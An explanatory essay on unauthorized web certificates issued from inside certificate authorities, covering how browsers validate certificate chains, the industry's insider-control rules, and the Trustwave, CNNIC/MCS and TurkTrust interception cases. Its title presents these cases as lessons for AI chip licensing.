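# Unauthorized certificates issued from inside certificate authorities, and what they teach about AI chip licenses

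## How web certificates work and who can misuse the power to sign them

A web certificate is a small signed file that ties a website's name to a public key. A browser uses it to check that the server on an encrypted connection belongs to google.com, say, and not to someone who has taken control of the network in between. Organizations called certificate authorities (CAs) sign these files. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of the CAs it accepts, called the root store. A team at the company that makes the browser or operating system, called the root program, decides which CAs to add to the list and which to remove.

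Misissuance occurs when a certificate authority signs a certificate that breaks the rules, whether by mistake or on purpose. The serious kind is an unauthorized certificate, which is issued for a name whose owner neither requested nor approved it. Outsiders have obtained such certificates by breaking into an authority. In several other documented cases, the authority's own staff, its management or an organization with delegated power used their existing access to produce the certificate. These insider cases now interest people outside web security because some proposals for governing AI would let advanced chips run only with a signed license, and whoever signed the licenses would hold a power much like a certificate authority's.

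### How a browser checks a certificate

Digital signatures use pairs of keys. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A root store is essentially a list of authorities' public keys.

Authorities do not sign websites' certificates with those root keys. The minimum rules that authorities and browser makers have agreed on, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, forbid it. The root key signs a subordinate CA certificate (also called an intermediate), which gives a second key the power to sign certificates, and the second key does the daily work. So when someone opens google.com, the check runs up a short chain:

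1. The server sends its own certificate along with the subordinate CA certificate above it.
2. The browser compares the name in the site's certificate with the name in the address bar, and today's date with the certificate's validity dates.
3. It takes the public key from the subordinate CA certificate and uses it to check the signature on the site's certificate. It also looks for the flag that permits that key to sign other certificates. Without the flag, any website owner could sign for any other website.
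4. It repeats the signature check one level up, and again if need be, until it arrives at a key in its root store. If it never arrives at one, the user gets a warning.
5. The server signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which proves that it holds the key and has not merely copied a public file.

Suppose that Google gets its certificates from Authority A. Authority B, in another country, has never dealt with Google, but its root key is also in the store. Someone at B signs a certificate that ties google.com to a key pair generated on a laptop. The laptop's owner runs the Wi-Fi in a hotel, intercepts a guest's request for google.com and answers with B's certificate. The name matches and the dates are valid. B's subordinate key verifies the signature on the site's certificate, and B's root key, which is in the store, verifies the signature on the subordinate CA certificate.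 The laptop holds the private key, so it passes the last step. The guest sees no warning, and the laptop decrypts everything and passes it on to the real Google, so the page works as usual.

The check does not test whether Google chose the authority that signed the certificate, so google.com's protection against unauthorized certificates is only as strong as the least careful authority in the root store.

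Google can publish a CAA record in the domain name system (DNS) that names the authorities allowed to sign for its domains, and the CA/Browser Forum requires every authority to check that record before signing. Because the browser does not check the record itself, the record protects against an honest mistake at B but not against a person at B who skips the check. Browser makers later added two checks of their own that partly close this gap. Key pinning is a built-in list of the keys accepted for a given site, and Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of what authorities sign.

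A subordinate CA can sign certificates for any domain its parent authority can, unless the parent writes limits into the subordinate's certificate. The main limit is a name constraint, a field listing the domains that the subordinate's key may sign for. A key constrained to example.com can sign a certificate for mail.example.com, but browsers will reject any certificate it signs for google.com. Name constraints are unusual among the safeguards against insiders because the browser enforces them, so they don't depend on anyone at the authority behaving well.

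Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has pressed authorities on this point for years. Kathleen Wilson (2011), who was in charge of its list of certificates, wrote to all the authorities in its program about outside organizations that could issue certificates under their roots. Authorities had to either restrict each organization technically to domains it had a right to, or disclose it and have an independent party publicly attest to its conduct. *CA/Communications*, Mozilla's collection of letters and surveys, includes a January 2018 instruction to disclose every subordinate CA certificate without such restrictions and a May 2022 question about public review of the unrestricted ones that outside organizations operate.

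### What an authority checks before it signs

The basic check is domain validation, which establishes that the applicant controls the name. In one common method, the authority gives the applicant a random value to place in the domain's DNS records, then looks it up. The CA/Browser Forum requires the value to have at least 112 bits of randomness, far too many to guess. The authority also has to confirm the result from several points on the internet (at least five remote ones from December 15, 2026), because an attacker who can divert traffic near one point can rarely do so near all of them. A certificate issued on this basis shows that the applicant controls the name but does not establish the applicant's identity.

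Extended validation is meant to give users trustworthy confirmation of the identity of the organization behind a site, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026). Under the Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, for example, an authority that relies on a lawyer's letter about the applicant must check with the licensing body that the lawyer is genuine, and then normally phone or write to the lawyer to confirm that the letter is authentic. These checks don't make google.com any harder to impersonate, though, because a browser will also accept a certificate for that name issued with domain validation alone.

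An authority may delegate part of the checking to a registration authority (RA), a partner that examines applicants on its behalf. An RA holds no signing key, but if the authority signs whatever the RA approves, the RA has nearly the same power as if it held one. Since a 2017 ballot, an authority has had to do the domain check itself and may delegate only the other checks, such as confirming a company's legal identity. A large customer can still act as an RA for its own organization, provided the authority confirms that the requested names fall within the customer's verified domains.

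The signing key sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on command and is built never to release the key. Authorities must use one certified to a recognized standard (level 3 of the US government's FIPS 140-2 or 140-3, or a Common Criteria equivalent). The device protects well against theft of the key, but not against an operator with valid credentials who sends it the wrong thing to sign, because it cannot detect whether a request passed the domain check. The browser cannot detect this either, since a certificate signed without any validation can match a carefully validated one in every field that the browser examines.

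### Cancelling a certificate, and why browsers keep their own lists

An authority that learns of a bad certificate must revoke it, which means cancelling it before it expires. The CA/Browser Forum sets the deadlines. The authority has 24 hours if it has evidence that the domain check was unreliable or that the site's private key has leaked, and at most five days if someone misused the certificate or if the authority issued it against the rules in some other way. For a subordinate CA certificate, the limit is seven days. The authority then publishes the cancellation in a certificate revocation list, a signed list that anyone can download. It may also run a server that answers queries about single certificates, using a protocol called OCSP.

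Browsers that made these queries generally loaded the page even when the authority's server didn't answer, because otherwise every outage at an authority would take down its customers' websites. But an attacker who can impersonate google.com on a hotel network can also block the query. Adam Langley, a Chrome engineer, wrote on the blog ImperialViolet (2012) that such a check is worthless "because it only works when you don't need it". The check also took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, and it revealed to the authority which sites each user was visiting.

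Browser makers at that time handled major incidents by shipping a software update. Google created the CRLSet, a list of blocked certificates that it pushes to Chrome, to avoid a full update for every emergency, as Langley recalled on ImperialViolet (2014). According to The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*, the list is now Chrome's main way of blocking certificates quickly, and Chrome generally does not check online whether a certificate has been revoked. The list also includes some ordinary revocations, but Google does not publish how it compiles the list. Firefox has a counterpart called OneCRL. Scott Helme's *crlite finally a fix for broken revocation* describes both as lists that the browser maker maintains and ships, which are effective but not on a large scale.

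Such lists are also useful against misuse from inside an authority, which is probably the more important reason to want them. The revocation list and the OCSP server both belong to the authority that signed the certificate. If the people in charge there created the bad certificate deliberately, the ordinary system relies on them to report themselves. A browser maker needs no cooperation from the authority to put a certificate on its block list, or to impose the heavier sanction of distrust, in which its browser stops accepting some or all of the authority's certificates, past and future. Mozilla has repeatedly reminded authorities in letters that they take part in its program at Mozilla's "sole discretion".

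Expiry also helps limit how long a certificate can be misused. Since March 2026, a site's certificate may last no more than 200 days, and the cap falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. The caps do not apply to subordinate CA certificates, which can remain valid for years.

### The rules meant to restrain insiders

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, and its rules bind an authority only because root programs enforce them. The Forum's rules on staff are in two documents, the Baseline Requirements (version 2.2.8 took effect in June 2026) and the *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025).

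Under the security document, anyone with authorized access to the systems that validate, approve, issue or revoke certificates holds a trusted role. The authority must document each role's duties and access, grant no more access than the job needs, and divide the work so that "no single person has complete control over sensitive operations". It must remove a person's access within 24 hours of their departure and review all accounts at least every three months.

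Explicit two-person rules do not cover the most common kind of signing, which is the signing of websites' certificates. The rules require more than one person to generate a CA's key, to back it up, store it or recover it ("using, at least, dual control"), and to get physical access to a system that holds a root key. For signing with a root key, the Baseline Requirements require only one authorized individual to give the command deliberately, although this person cannot reach the machine alone. For the subordinate keys that sign websites' certificates, they require multi-factor authentication on every account that can directly cause a certificate to be issued, but they do not require a second person to approve each certificate. Such a requirement would be hard to meet, since software now handles most requests from start to finish.

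Until 2025, authorities had to assign trusted roles in line with "multi-party control", under which two or more people must each log in before either gets access. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot NS-008v3* (2025) replaced that requirement with separation of duties, with all three browser makers and all fifteen authorities that voted in favor. The change was probably meant to tidy the wording rather than weaken the rule, since requiring two logins suits access to a locked room better than the assignment of job roles. But an auditor can test whether a door needs two badges more easily than whether "no single person has complete control", and multi-party control now applies only to physical access to root systems.

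The Baseline Requirements contain very little about background checks. Before anyone starts work on issuing certificates, the authority must "verify the identity and trustworthiness of such person". The section on background check procedures is blank, so each authority decides for itself what counts as trustworthy. The section on sanctions for unauthorized actions is also blank. The Requirements follow a standard outline, and the Forum leaves a section blank until it has decided what, if anything, to put there.

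Certificate authorities must log every request, validation, approval and issuance, along with the personnel involved, and keep the records for at least two years. They must also check the logs for tampering, with either continuous automated monitoring or a staff review at least every 31 days, and begin responding to any alert within 24 hours. The reviewers hold trusted roles at the same authority, so their checks work against one dishonest employee among honest colleagues, but much less well if they report to the person who ordered an unauthorized certificate.

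Outside audits are supposed to cover that case. An independent auditor examines the authority under an accepted scheme, either WebTrust or a European standard from ETSI. Each audit covers at most a year, with no gaps between periods, and the authority must publish the report within three months of the period's end. Even if the auditor finds a bad certificate signed on the first day of a year-long period, the public might not learn of it for fifteen months. The authority must also check its own work each quarter by examining a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates it has issued. This is a sensible way to catch systematic faults, but with the minimum sample, a single bad certificate has only a 3% chance of being selected. If there are $k$ bad certificates in the quarter, the chance of selecting at least one is about $1 - 0.97^k$, which reaches one half only when $k$ is around 23.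 Even then, the examiner may not notice anything wrong if whoever signed the certificate also filled in a plausible validation record.

A subordinate CA under technical constraints, such as name constraints, does not need an outside audit. The authority that signed its certificate does the quarterly sampling instead. This seems reasonable because a constrained key can do so little.

### Breaking in, and three ways of not needing to

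In the best-known misuse of a CA's power, an outsider broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and used its systems to sign certificates for prominent domains. Mozilla removed DigiNotar's root from its products. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson then wrote to all the other authorities, attributing the removal to DigiNotar's failure to detect and contain the breach promptly and to tell Mozilla about it. She told them to search their systems for signs of intrusion, to confirm that every account able to issue certificates used multi-factor authentication, and to block requests for high-profile names automatically until someone had verified them by hand. These measures mostly defend against outsiders. Multi-factor authentication, for example, stops a thief who has stolen an employee's password, but it doesn't stop the employee from misusing their own account.

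An insider has three broad routes to the same result.

An employee whose account can cause a certificate to be issued can bypass the checks by entering a name that nobody has validated, or by falsely marking the validation as done. Separation of duties, logs and self-audits all apply to this route, and the rules on staff fit it better than they fit any other route.

Management can sell or lend the authority's signing power, typically by signing a subordinate CA certificate for a customer who wants to issue certificates for other people's domains. Controls on staff do almost nothing to prevent this, because the organization itself has decided to misuse its power. Two authorized people enter the secure room, one gives the command, the log records it correctly, and nobody exceeds their role. The remaining safeguards are the outside auditor, the browser makers, and the rule that a root CA is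 responsible for a subordinate CA's conduct as if it had issued the certificates itself.

A delegate can misuse the power the authority gave it. The delegate may be an RA that approves applicants it never checked, or a company that received a subordinate CA certificate for one purpose and used it for another. The authority may be acting in good faith and still not know about the misuse, because the records and employees involved are the delegate's. Contracts and audits take time to affect what the delegate does, but name constraints work immediately if the authority has set them.

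All three are harder to detect than a break-in, because an intruder has to get in, and that leaves traces such as strange logins, malicious software and traffic at odd hours. The signatures don't explain the difference, since the intruder's certificates from DigiNotar had valid ones too. The CA/Browser Forum lists examples of events that should set off an alarm, and nearly all are signs of an intruder, such as repeated login attempts, reconnaissance by attackers and unauthorized access. The list is open-ended, so going around a control would also count if anyone noticed. But an employee who signs one extra certificate during normal hours, from their usual desk, matches none of the examples.

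Nobody steals a key in the inside cases, either. Under the Baseline Requirements, a private key is compromised when an unauthorized person has learned it or had access to it. The people who use the CA's key in these cases are authorized to use it, so by that definition the key is not compromised and nobody has a reason to replace it. The Baseline Requirements also do not require an authority to notify anyone else when it issues a certificate, so Authority B in the earlier example could sign for google.com and would have no duty to tell Google. Before the public logs existed, Google would normally have found out only if somebody saw the certificate in use and recognized it as wrong.

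"Inside" describes where the certificate came from and implies nothing about motive. An engineer may type the first real domain name that comes to mind into a test form. A manager may honestly believe that a customer will keep a subordinate CA certificate on its own network. One stated aim of the security rules is to limit the harm that staff can do "whether intentionally or unintentionally". The browser accepts the certificate either way, and the damage depends mostly on who holds its private key. If the key never left a test machine and the engineer wiped it the same afternoon, nobody was ever in danger, but an outsider who finds the certificate has to trust the authority's account of this.

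## Trustwave, 2012: an authority sells a certificate for intercepting traffic

Trustwave, a Chicago security company that also ran a certificate authority, sold a corporate customer a subordinate CA certificate so that the customer could read encrypted web traffic on its own network. The sale was a company decision, not the result of a break-in or an employee overstepping their role. Trustwave wrote a policy to govern the sale and inspected the customer's premises.

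The certificate went into an interception proxy, a device that sits between an office network and the internet and impersonates each site a user visits. Companies buy these devices for data loss prevention (DLP), which means scanning outgoing traffic for material that should not leave. Trustwave explained the process in a blog post, which is now on the site of its new owner, LevelBlue, with LevelBlue's name in place of Trustwave's. When an employee opened google.com, for example, the device accepted the connection itself and made a second connection to the real site. It generated a new key pair, whose private key existed only for the duration of the request, and signed a certificate tying google.com to the public key. It then presented that certificate to the employee's browser, which showed no warning because the chain led through the customer's subordinate certificate to Trustwave's root.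 The device could then decrypt the traffic and pass it to the DLP system.

This is the hotel Wi-Fi attack described earlier, except that the authority knew about it and was paid.

A company can inspect its staff's traffic without a public authority. It can create a private CA, install that CA's key on every computer it manages, and let the proxy sign certificates with that CA. On Mozilla's bug tracker, mozilla_bugzilla's *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates* asked Mozilla to stop trusting Trustwave. In the discussion that followed, Gregory Maxwell asked why Trustwave's customer hadn't used a private CA. Marsh Ray answered that in a firm with more than 10,000 employees, installing the key is "a minor military operation". Some phones offer no menu for it, many applications keep their own lists of authorities, and visitors come and go every day. A public certificate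 saves a lot of this work, and it also works on devices the company doesn't manage, where a private CA's certificate works only if the owner installs the key. Techdirt's *Trustwave Admits It Issued A Certificate To Allow Company To Run Man-In-The-Middle* drew attention to employees who logged into private accounts from their own devices, and Christopher Soghoian, a privacy activist, worried about visitors using the Wi-Fi in a lobby.

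### What the safeguards prevented

Brian Trzupek, a Trustwave vice president, defended the arrangement in the bug discussion. He said that the subordinate key was in a hardware security module from which nobody could export it, that Trustwave had audited the customer on site, and that the customer showed its users a policy on network use.

The hardware module prevented an administrator at the customer from copying the subordinate key to a laptop. It also generated the keys for the impersonating certificates, so nobody could take away a working certificate for google.com. But Trzupek denied only that the customer could create certificates at will "AND extract the private keys" for use elsewhere (the capitals are his). The customer could still create certificates for sites it did not own, which was the purpose of the device.

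Several critics asked what would stop the customer from sending other people's traffic through the box. mozilla_bugzilla, who worked in networking, thought this would be easy. Trzupek replied that the device had to sit on the path the traffic took, and that the customer was not an internet provider and controlled only its own internal network. This was a fair answer about the customer, but it didn't address the fact that browsers would have accepted the certificate on any network.

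One participant also pointed out that a key that never leaves its module can still sign a certificate for a second CA whose key is somewhere else. Somebody later posted the text of the certificate in the thread. It had no name constraints and a path length limit of 1, so a browser would have accepted one more level of CA beneath it. The hardware alone didn't prevent the customer from creating such a CA, though the proxy's software may have, and there is no evidence that the customer ever created one.

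The on-site audit examined physical security, particularly whether anyone could move the boxes to another network, and probably made that less likely. But an inspection covers only the days on which it happens, and the inspector was also the seller. Trzupek did not describe any continuing check on which certificates the device signed.

The policy shown to users bears on whether employees had agreed to monitoring, but Mozilla's rule protected websites. Mozilla reserved the right to drop an authority that deliberately signed certificates without the knowledge of the parties named in them, which here were websites such as Google or an employee's bank. Those websites had not agreed to anything, and the employee could not agree on their behalf.

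Trustwave could not use a name constraint, because a certificate limited to the customer's own domains would have made the proxy useless.

### How it came out

Readers learned of the certificate from a notice Trustwave posted on the web page where it kept its policies. No browser, auditor or monitoring system had caught it. Appelbaum (2012), in *the CA sub-CA smoking gun*, copied the notice, dated 26 January 2012. In it, Trustwave said that authorities commonly issued subordinate roots to enterprises for "transparently managing encrypted traffic", and that it had done so "like many of our peers". It said it would now revoke all of them because of "events of the past year", which had included the DigiNotar breach.

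A week after that date, on 2 February, Tate (2012) posted *Subordinate-CAs from trusted roots for 'managing encrypted traffic'* to Mozilla's security policy list, asking whether anyone else read the notice as an admission that Trustwave had sold the means to intercept traffic. Stephen Schultze replied that the phrase was unclear and that somebody should ask. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson later said she first heard of the matter that same day, when Trustwave contacted her soon after the post appeared. Trustwave had disclosed the practice on its policy page but had not told Mozilla, whose rule was at stake. Whatever Trustwave had answered to Wilson's 2011 letter about outside issuers, it had not alerted her.

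Some of the details that came out over the following weeks were hard to reconcile. Trustwave's notice had referred to "organizations" and "all subordinate roots", but its blog post, published two days after Tate's message, said there had been only one such certificate. Mozilla's engineers then prepared a patch that blocked two. Wilson relayed the explanation that Trustwave had issued one certificate and later reissued it to make some technical changes. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, both certificates carried the same public key, so whoever held the matching private key could use either one. A participant quoted Trustwave's revocation list as dating one revocation to 10 February and the other to 15 February. If those dates are right, neither certificate had been revoked when Tate wrote, and the device could still have used the other certificate for five days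 after the first was revoked.

The date of the sale is also uncertain. Wilson reported that Trustwave created the certificate in April 2011. But a participant in the thread found a policy document on Trustwave's website for a customer called Micros Systems, and it reproduced a certificate valid from 1 April 2010. That certificate had the same issuer and serial number as one of the two that Mozilla blocked. An authority is supposed to use each serial number only once, so this was very likely the same certificate. Trustwave had declined to name its customer, and neither company confirmed the match in the thread. Both dates could be right if Trustwave reissued the certificate in April 2011, though Wilson didn't describe it that way.

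The extra year matters for judging how well the outside audit worked. Ian Grigg, who contributed to the first version of Mozilla's policy, used the 2011 date. He remarked that the subordinate certificate had not lasted a full audit cycle, which might mean that audits were doing some good. If the certificate dates from 2010, it probably lasted through a full cycle.

An outside firm audited Trustwave under the WebTrust scheme. Wilson reported that nobody had told the auditor what the project was for, and that the auditor reviewed the issuance of the subordinate certificate but not its operation or use, which were out of scope. The issuance itself showed no violation, because an authorized person had signed a subordinate certificate for a real customer under a written policy. The violation was in what the customer's device signed afterwards. Grigg suspected that authorities and auditors often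 treated subordinates as somebody else's responsibility, on a principle of "don't ask, don't tell".

### How common was it?

Trustwave's remark about its peers drew quick denials. Within two hours of Tate's message, Robin Alden of the authority Comodo wrote that the company had rejected a request for such a certificate. Comodo's chief executive, Melih Abdulhayoglu, told Silicon UK that the request came from a hardware provider with a "sizeable offer". Later the same day, Steve Roylance of GlobalSign wrote that large enterprises had made several such requests over the previous couple of years, and that GlobalSign had declined them all and advised the companies to set up private CAs. These statements were self-serving, but they are good evidence of demand because neither company had any reason to invent customers it had turned away.

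The evidence that other authorities said yes is weaker and mostly second-hand. Tom Ritter copied several messages from another mailing list into Tate's thread. In one, the security researcher Peter Gutmann wrote that he had a certificate for google.com from an interception proxy, but that his source had asked him not to reveal the details because they would identify the intermediate CA. Grigg recalled that when Mozilla wrote its first policy, people claimed that two organizations on the root list were intercepting traffic in some way. They would not produce evidence, citing non-disclosure agreements and their jobs, so the allegations went no further.

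Lucky Green, in another of the messages that Ritter copied, described the ordinary trade in subordinate certificates. One that a company could run in-house, with unlimited issuance, had a list price of about $50,000 a year, or $35,000 if the buyer waited until the end of the seller's financial year. The contracts let the authority audit how many certificates the customer had issued, but Green had never seen an authority do so, because there was no business case for it. Most of these buyers presumably wanted certificates for their own servers. But where the authority had set no technical limit, the buyer had the same power as Trustwave's customer, and only the contract restricted its use. GlobalSign still had customers in this position. When Schultze asked about its in-house product, Roylance said the company was moving customers to constrained certificates and planned to finish by July.

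Vendors selling security products to the same companies also disagreed about how common the practice was. In Computerworld's *Trustwave admits issuing man-in-the-middle digital certificate, Mozilla debates punishment* (2012), Calum MacLeod of Venafi said it was common in the industry, while Mark Bower of Voltage Security called it highly unusual. Trustwave was not consistent either. Its Nicholas Percoco described the sale as a one-time deal, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Warning Certificate Authorities About Issuing MITM SSL Certs*.

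### Should the authority that confesses lose its root?

Most commenters in the bug thread wanted Mozilla to remove Trustwave's roots. Soghoian argued that Trustwave had abused its power and should lose its root. Authorities usually defend subordinate certificates by saying that a customer needs many certificates for its own servers, but Trustwave knew at the time of sale that its customer would impersonate other people's sites. Another commenter thought the case was worse than DigiNotar's because Trustwave had broken the policy on purpose, whereas DigiNotar had been attacked.

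Some people also objected on grounds of fairness. Eddy Nigg, who ran the authority StartCom, asked why authorities that turned such customers away and paid for strict controls should be treated the same as one that had not. Nigg did not call for removing Trustwave's root, and later wrote that removal was probably not urgent because the problem seemed to have been corrected. Others who took up his point argued that if Trustwave kept its root, it would have taken the money and suffered no penalty, and any authority could do as it liked so long as it revoked the certificate afterwards.

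On the other side, Jan Schejbal accepted that Trustwave had blatantly violated the policy but noted that it seemed to have stopped and come forward without outside pressure. He warned that if Mozilla removed Trustwave's roots, every other authority with a similar certificate would try as hard as possible to hide it. Ray agreed, and added that the policy was loose enough for someone to claim it allowed interception in a closed environment. Grigg flatly disagreed with Ray's reading of the policy, pointing out that authorities sell certificates precisely to prevent interception.

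To model the disagreement, let $L$ be what an authority loses if browsers remove its root, $p$ the chance that someone discovers the violation if the authority keeps quiet, and $d$ what the authority loses by confessing. Confessing is the better choice only if $d < pL$. If Mozilla removes the roots of those who confess, then $d$ is at least $L$, and silence is better whenever discovery is less than certain. Trustwave's certificate had been in use for most of a year, perhaps nearly two, without anyone outside noticing, so $p$ was probably small, which favors leniency toward those who confess. But a small $d$ also makes an authority's first sale of such a certificate less risky, because the authority can limit its loss to $d$ by confessing later.

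To get around this problem, one participant suggested that Mozilla congratulate Trustwave and then distrust it anyway, reasoning that authorities that hid such certificates would be caught when the certificates were found in use, and Mozilla could treat them even more harshly. That only works if $p$ is high. Ray, who favored leniency, proposed raising $p$ by having Firefox recognize suspicious subordinate certificates and send the whole chain to Mozilla and to public research projects as evidence. He also wanted Mozilla to remove any authority that would not promise in writing never to issue such certificates.

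Kai Engert, who worked on the security library inside Firefox, asked what Mozilla should do if another authority's certificate turned up in an interception proxy and the authority plausibly denied having known. If Mozilla treated that authority better than Trustwave, which had told the truth, it would be rewarding ignorance, or the pretense of it. If it punished every such authority regardless of what it knew, any employee of a customer with a proxy could destroy the authority that had supplied the certificate. Engert disliked interception devices and said he would have joined the call for punishment if Mozilla had announced the penalty in advance. Because it had not, he was willing to accept probation.

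Much of the case for leniency depended on the disclosure being voluntary, which no outsider could verify. One critic suspected somebody inside Trustwave had been about to talk. Ritter trusted the company more because it had revoked the certificates, but still thought something bad had probably happened first. Trustwave denied any compromise and pointed to the attacks on other authorities in 2011.

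Schejbal also suggested a milder penalty than removal, in which Mozilla would replace Trustwave's root with a version whose path length limit left no room for subordinate CAs. Engert explained that this would fail because an authority needs at least one subordinate CA for its own daily signing, and a browser cannot detect whether that subordinate is in the authority's building or a customer's.

### The block, and what other browser makers did

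Mozilla kept the roots and blocked both subordinate certificates. Wilson had said early on that a "death sentence" for Trustwave would be extreme, and she closed the request as one Mozilla would not carry out. Jeffrey Walton (2012), in *Trustwave and Mozilla (Resolved)*, complained that Mozilla had rewarded a violation of trust.

The block added protection even though Trustwave had revoked the certificates. An interception proxy can easily block a browser's revocation check, and browsers of the time usually loaded the page when the check failed. Engert described how an authority could exploit this by issuing a subordinate certificate, calling it a mistake, revoking it at once and still giving it to the customer, who would block revocation checks on its own network. A block inside the browser works regardless of the network, but only if it lists the correct serial numbers. The first version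 of Mozilla's patch had them wrong and would have missed both certificates. A reviewer caught the error before release.

Other companies moved more slowly or said less. Linux distributions also use Mozilla's security library, and Red Hat shipped the fix in June and July (Huzaifa Sidhpurwala, *nss*, 2012). Apple announced its update on 19 September, more than seven months after Tate's message. It explained in *About the security content of OS X Mountain Lion v10.8.2* (2012) that Trustwave's subordinate had made it possible to intercept encrypted communications and that OS X would now treat it as untrusted. Google blocked the shared public key in Chrome, and Chromium's block list still includes it. There seems to be no public record of Microsoft doing anything comparable. None of these companies is known to have removed Trustwave's roots over the sale.

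### Mozilla's letter of 17 February

Mozilla spared Trustwave but set out what would happen to the next authority. Kathleen Wilson (2012), in *Mozilla Communication*, wrote to every authority in the program on 17 February. She ruled out any use of a subordinate CA to intercept traffic for other people's domains, even on a closed network, which had been Trustwave's main defense.

Authorities had until 2 March to reply. By 27 April they had to revoke any existing subordinate that could be used for interception, destroy the hardware modules that held its keys, and send Mozilla the serial number so that it could block the certificate. If an interception certificate was found after that date, Mozilla might remove the root above it, the authority's other roots, and even the roots of other authorities that had cross-signed its certificates (vouched for them with their own keys). The last threat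 gave authorities a reason to care about one another's conduct. Johnathan Nightingale told the public the same thing for the Firefox team in *Message to Certificate Authorities about Subordinate CAs*, and a reader commented that Mozilla was in effect offering an amnesty.

That seems right, and the design was sensible in terms of the earlier inequality. It let authorities confess to past sales with little consequence and threatened a severe penalty for later ones, which also met Engert's demand for advance notice. But Mozilla had no new means of detection to back up the threat. Wilson also asked only about existing subordinates, so an authority that had quietly revoked its own in the two weeks since Tate's message could truthfully answer that it had none. Schejbal had wanted authorities to disclose past ones as well.

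The suggested answers were also rather weak. An authority could reply that its subordinates were "technically and/or contractually restricted" to domains they owned. Schultze objected that neither Mozilla nor its users could enforce a contract between two other parties, or even know what was in it. Engert asked whether an authority could give this answer and then escape blame when its customer broke the contract. Wilson replied that it could not, because Mozilla would act on what it found after 27 April, whatever the authority had answered.

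She published the answers on 5 March. *An update on the TLS MITM situation*, a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, reported that most authorities claimed innocence. Verizon Business, Keynectis and GlobalSign gave explanations and asked for more time, and Keynectis was inspecting its customers in person. Green wrote that if the reports were true, Trustwave really had been the exception, but he clearly had trouble believing them. The authorities would have given the same answers whether there were almost no other offenders or the offenders had revoked their certificates in time or decided to keep quiet.

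### Constrain, or disclose and audit

The lasting change was a rule that Mozilla had drafted before the case. Schultze complained that the problem would probably have come to light months sooner if Mozilla had adopted the rule when it first wrote it. Mozilla published the new policy on 14 February 2013 (*CA/PolicyVersion2.1*) and applied it to all subordinate CA certificates issued after 15 May of that year (Mozilla, 2013).

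The rule requires an authority either to constrain each subordinate's certificate technically, for example with a name constraint, or to disclose the subordinate publicly and have it audited to the standard of Mozilla's policy. Contractual limits are no longer enough. Wilson's draft had specified an independent auditor with access to the subordinate's internal operations, which had been out of scope at Trustwave.

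Under this rule, Trustwave could not have made its sale without either making the product unusable or letting an auditor inspect a machine that routinely signed certificates for google.com. That is a large improvement on 2011. However, the disclosure option works only for subordinates that the authority declares, and Gutmann pointed out during the debate that management might not know of one. If a government served a secret order on an employee with access to the signing process, he wrote, the company's managers could sincerely deny that any such subordinate existed. Schejbal doubted that this kind of order could compel an employee to sign anything, since it covers handing over records. But a bribed employee could also create a subordinate without management's knowledge.

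Enforcing the rule took much longer than drafting it. Mozilla was still checking authorities' compliance in May 2014 (*Checking Compliance Status with Updated CA Certificate Policy*, 2014). Browser makers now collect the disclosures in a shared database, the CCADB, and in *CCADB Policy 2.1 Published and Effective*, Ben Wilson (2026) announced another clarification of what authorities must disclose about who owns a subordinate CA. Despite the rule and the threat of removal, the Chinese authority CNNIC issued an unconstrained subordinate certificate to a company called MCS Holdings in 2015, and it ended up in an interception proxy.

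## CNNIC and MCS Holdings, 2015: a delegated certificate in an interception proxy

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) manages the .cn domain registry, and in 2015 it also ran a certificate authority that almost every browser accepted. That March, it gave Mideast Communication Systems (MCS Holdings), a company in Cairo, a subordinate CA certificate for testing. MCS put the key into a firewall that intercepted web traffic, and Google knew about it within a day or two. Trustwave's customer had intercepted traffic for at least most of a year before anyone outside heard of it. The main reason for the difference is probably key pinning, which was still new when Trustwave's device was running.

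### What key pinning adds to the check

Key pinning lets a browser check whether a certificate comes from an authority that the site uses, which the ordinary check does not test. The browser maker builds in a list that pairs each listed domain with the fingerprints (short hashes) of a few public keys, usually those of authorities the site has chosen. When someone opens google.com, the browser first verifies the chain of certificates in the usual way. It then computes the fingerprint of each public key in that chain and looks for it in Google's entry. If none of them match, the browser refuses the connection, even though every signature is valid.

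A hotel guest whose browser pinned Google's keys would therefore see an error page, and the laptop in the middle would get nothing. The mismatch is also useful as evidence, because on a pinned site it usually means that an authority has signed for a name it should not have. A commenter on Princeton CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates* found a function in Chrome's source code that seemed to report pin failures on Google's own domains back to Google if the user had turned on diagnostic reporting. The commenter warned that an attacker who controls the network could block the report.

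Pinning protects only the sites on the browser's list, and most sites were never on it. Somebody has to add each entry by hand and keep it up to date, and if a site moves to a new authority without telling the browser maker, its visitors can't connect. Pinning also fails if one of the authorities in Google's own entry signs the bad certificate, because a key in the chain then matches the entry.

According to the same comments, Chrome also deliberately skips the pin check when the chain ends at a root that the user or an employer has installed on the computer. Otherwise Chrome would stop working at every company that inspects its staff's traffic with a private CA.

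### TurkTrust and ANSSI

In January 2013 the public learned that TurkTrust, a Turkish certificate authority, had accidentally issued two subordinate CA certificates. It had meant to sell two ordinary site certificates, but a configuration error in 2011 gave both the power to sign other certificates. One went to a bank and the other to EGO, a public body in Ankara, which seems to have first used it as intended, to secure its webmail. Then, by TurkTrust's account, an EGO administrator loaded it into a firewall that intercepted traffic. This produced a certificate covering names under google.com, according to Trend Micro's *Microsoft Security Advisory* (2015).

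Google discovered the interception. The readers at Princeton CITP suspected that Chrome's pin reports had revealed it, and one asked Google to confirm this.

Two years later, Mozilla recalled in *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* that nobody had ever established how the office in Ankara worked out that its certificate could do this, or whether it had just been lucky. The penalty was mild. Mozilla blocked the two certificates and put TurkTrust's application for a new root with extended validation on hold for about five months, until the company had completed an additional audit. TurkTrust's existing customers noticed nothing, because the roots they depended on stayed in place.

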